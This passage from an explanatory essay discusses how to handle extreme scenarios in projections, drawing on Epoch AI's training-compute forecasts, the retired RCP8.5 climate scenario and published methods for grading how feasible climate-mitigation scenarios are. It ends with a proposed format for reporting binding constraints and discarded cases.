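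Epoch AI could instead have repaired the aggressive case by assuming fewer large models. That case has 56 models that each use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, compared with 11 in the median case. Lowering that number would also have reduced electricity use, and a company that spends $1 trillion on one cluster might well leave fewer chips for its rivals. The choice of repair affects the result because the projection estimates how many models will exceed a given amount of compute, and for 2030 that count is more sensitive to the total number of models than to investment.

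Epoch AI made the cut by hand, and the model does not calculate how power limits would affect investment. Anyone who reuses the model with higher spending therefore has to repeat the check.

### When readers ignore the label

Keeping an extreme case can be useful, for example as a bounding estimate. If the case is impossible, its label should name the limit it ignores.

But readers may overlook the label, as happened with RCP8.5, a climate scenario with very high emissions. E&E News' *The worst case climate scenario is gone* explains that RCP8.5 was largely a thought exercise to help policymakers prepare for the worst impacts and was never a likely outcome. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, describes how the US president posted in 2026 that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong, after Van Vuuren's group dropped this level of emissions as implausible.

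Extreme warming is still possible, even though the old top scenario's emissions are now considered implausible. The new top scenario has lower emissions, but the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7* notes that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 because the climate's response is uncertain.

### Grades instead of a verdict

For soft constraints, a yes-or-no verdict hides how difficult a scenario would be to achieve. Warszawski, Kriegler and colleagues (2021), in *All options, not silver bullets, needed to limit global warming to 1.5°C*, graded 50 scenarios from a 2018 IPCC report. All of them limit warming to 1.5 °C by 2100, although some exceed it by up to 0.1 °C along the way. The researchers set two upper bounds, based on published estimates, for how much each of five measures could contribute by 2050:

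| Measure | Reasonable up to | Challenging up to |
|---|---|---|
| CO₂ removal with geological storage | 3 billion tonnes a year | 7 billion tonnes a year |
| CO₂ removal by forests and soils | 2.5 billion tonnes a year | 8.6 billion tonnes a year |
| Cut in CO₂ per unit of energy since 2018 | 75% | 93% |
| Cut in energy demand since 2018 | 0% | 40% |
| Cut in methane emissions since 2018 | 54% | 67% |

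Using a measure beyond the upper bound of the challenging range counts as speculative. None of the 50 scenarios kept all five measures at reasonable levels. Twenty-two stayed within the challenging range, and the other 28 used at least one measure at a speculative level. The most overused measure was CO₂ removal with geological storage, which only ten scenarios kept at a reasonable level. One well-known scenario relied on removing 16.1 billion tonnes a year this way, more than twice the upper bound of the challenging range.

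Warszawski and colleagues concluded that just under half of the scenarios offer a realistic chance of meeting the target. That estimate seems generous, because they graded each measure separately. A scenario with all five measures at the top of the challenging range would pass, even though the combination is much less likely than any one of them. The bounds also don't account for competition for land between new forests and energy crops. The researchers acknowledge that competition between the measures could lower the chance further.

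One of the bounds is also partly circular. One scenario that passed cuts energy demand by 40%, exactly the upper bound for "challenging". The researchers based their bounds on energy demand partly on the paper that introduced this scenario, so it was very unlikely to fail that part of the test.

*A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) uses a more detailed system, which grades each scenario as a low, medium or high concern on 24 indicators in every decade. For example, concern about wind power becomes medium if its share of electricity rises by 10 percentage points in a decade, and high at 20 points. The paper describes the grades as a way to locate problems rather than a "final judgement", and an accompanying online tool lets users change the thresholds.

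Combining many grades into one score can hide a serious problem. Brutschin and colleagues use a geometric mean to limit how far a good grade in one area can make up for a bad one in another, but this works only if higher scores are better. If higher scores mean more concern, a geometric mean makes the problem look smaller than an ordinary average would. Scores of 1 and 3, for example, have an ordinary average of 2 but a geometric mean of 1.7. On either scale, an average should never include a broken hard constraint, because no number of easy steps can make up for an impossible one.

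Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, criticise such ratings more broadly. To set a threshold, researchers need to know the combined effect of everything that helps or hinders a measure. A limit on carbon prices based only on economic damage, for example, leaves out public resistance. Thresholds also vary between countries and change over time, and what is feasible depends on who is supposed to act. Grades for different measures may not be comparable either. Jewell and Cherp doubt one study's finding that public acceptance is a barrier for electric cars but not for solar power, because the evidence for the two was probably based on different definitions.

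Jewell and Cherp suggest comparing scenarios with similar changes in the past, such as how quickly countries have replaced fossil fuels in electricity generation. Critics reply that better policies and falling costs could make the future different. Jewell and Cherp answer that policies and falling costs also shaped those past changes. This is a fair reply, but history is a weaker guide when a technology has no close precedent.

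Sevekari, Brown and colleagues add in *Justice can and should become a part of feasibility assessments* that such assessments rarely consider how climate policies affect vulnerable people, an omission that could undermine a policy's success.

These criticisms make a single overall grade hard to defend. Separate grades are still useful if readers can see the thresholds, because a reader who disagrees with one threshold can then regrade the scenario.

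### A reporting format

A report on a high scenario should give its inputs, the type of each bound, the joint percentile, the binding constraint and how far that constraint would have to be relaxed for the scenario to be possible. The table gives these for the training compute example from the second section, with the added assumption that there is only enough power for a cluster 5 times as fast as the median one.

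| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Spending 5x the median, price-performance 1.5x, run length 2x, for a total of 15x |
| Type of each bound | 95th percentiles for the inputs; a soft constraint for power, based on the supply available that year |
| Joint percentile before the power limit | 99.3rd if the inputs are independent, 97.4th if every pair has a correlation of 0.5 |
| Binding constraint | Power: the scenario needs a cluster 7.5x as fast as the median, but the supply supports only 5x |
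| Relaxation needed | 1.5x as much power, chips 1.5x as energy-efficient, or a run 3x the median length instead of 2x |

The report should also state how the analyst handled the conflict. Capping the run at the power limit reduces it to 10 times the median and leaves a third of the chips idle. A company that expected the power shortage would probably spend only 3.3 times the median, so a redesigned model would lower spending instead. With the power limit in place, the chance of a run at least 10 times the median is about 1 in 250 if the inputs are independent.

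If the analyst discarded cases, the report should give the share removed and show how removing them changed the inputs. For the three-factor example, one sentence is enough: "The limit removed 12.5% of cases and lowered each factor's chance of being high from 50% to 43%."
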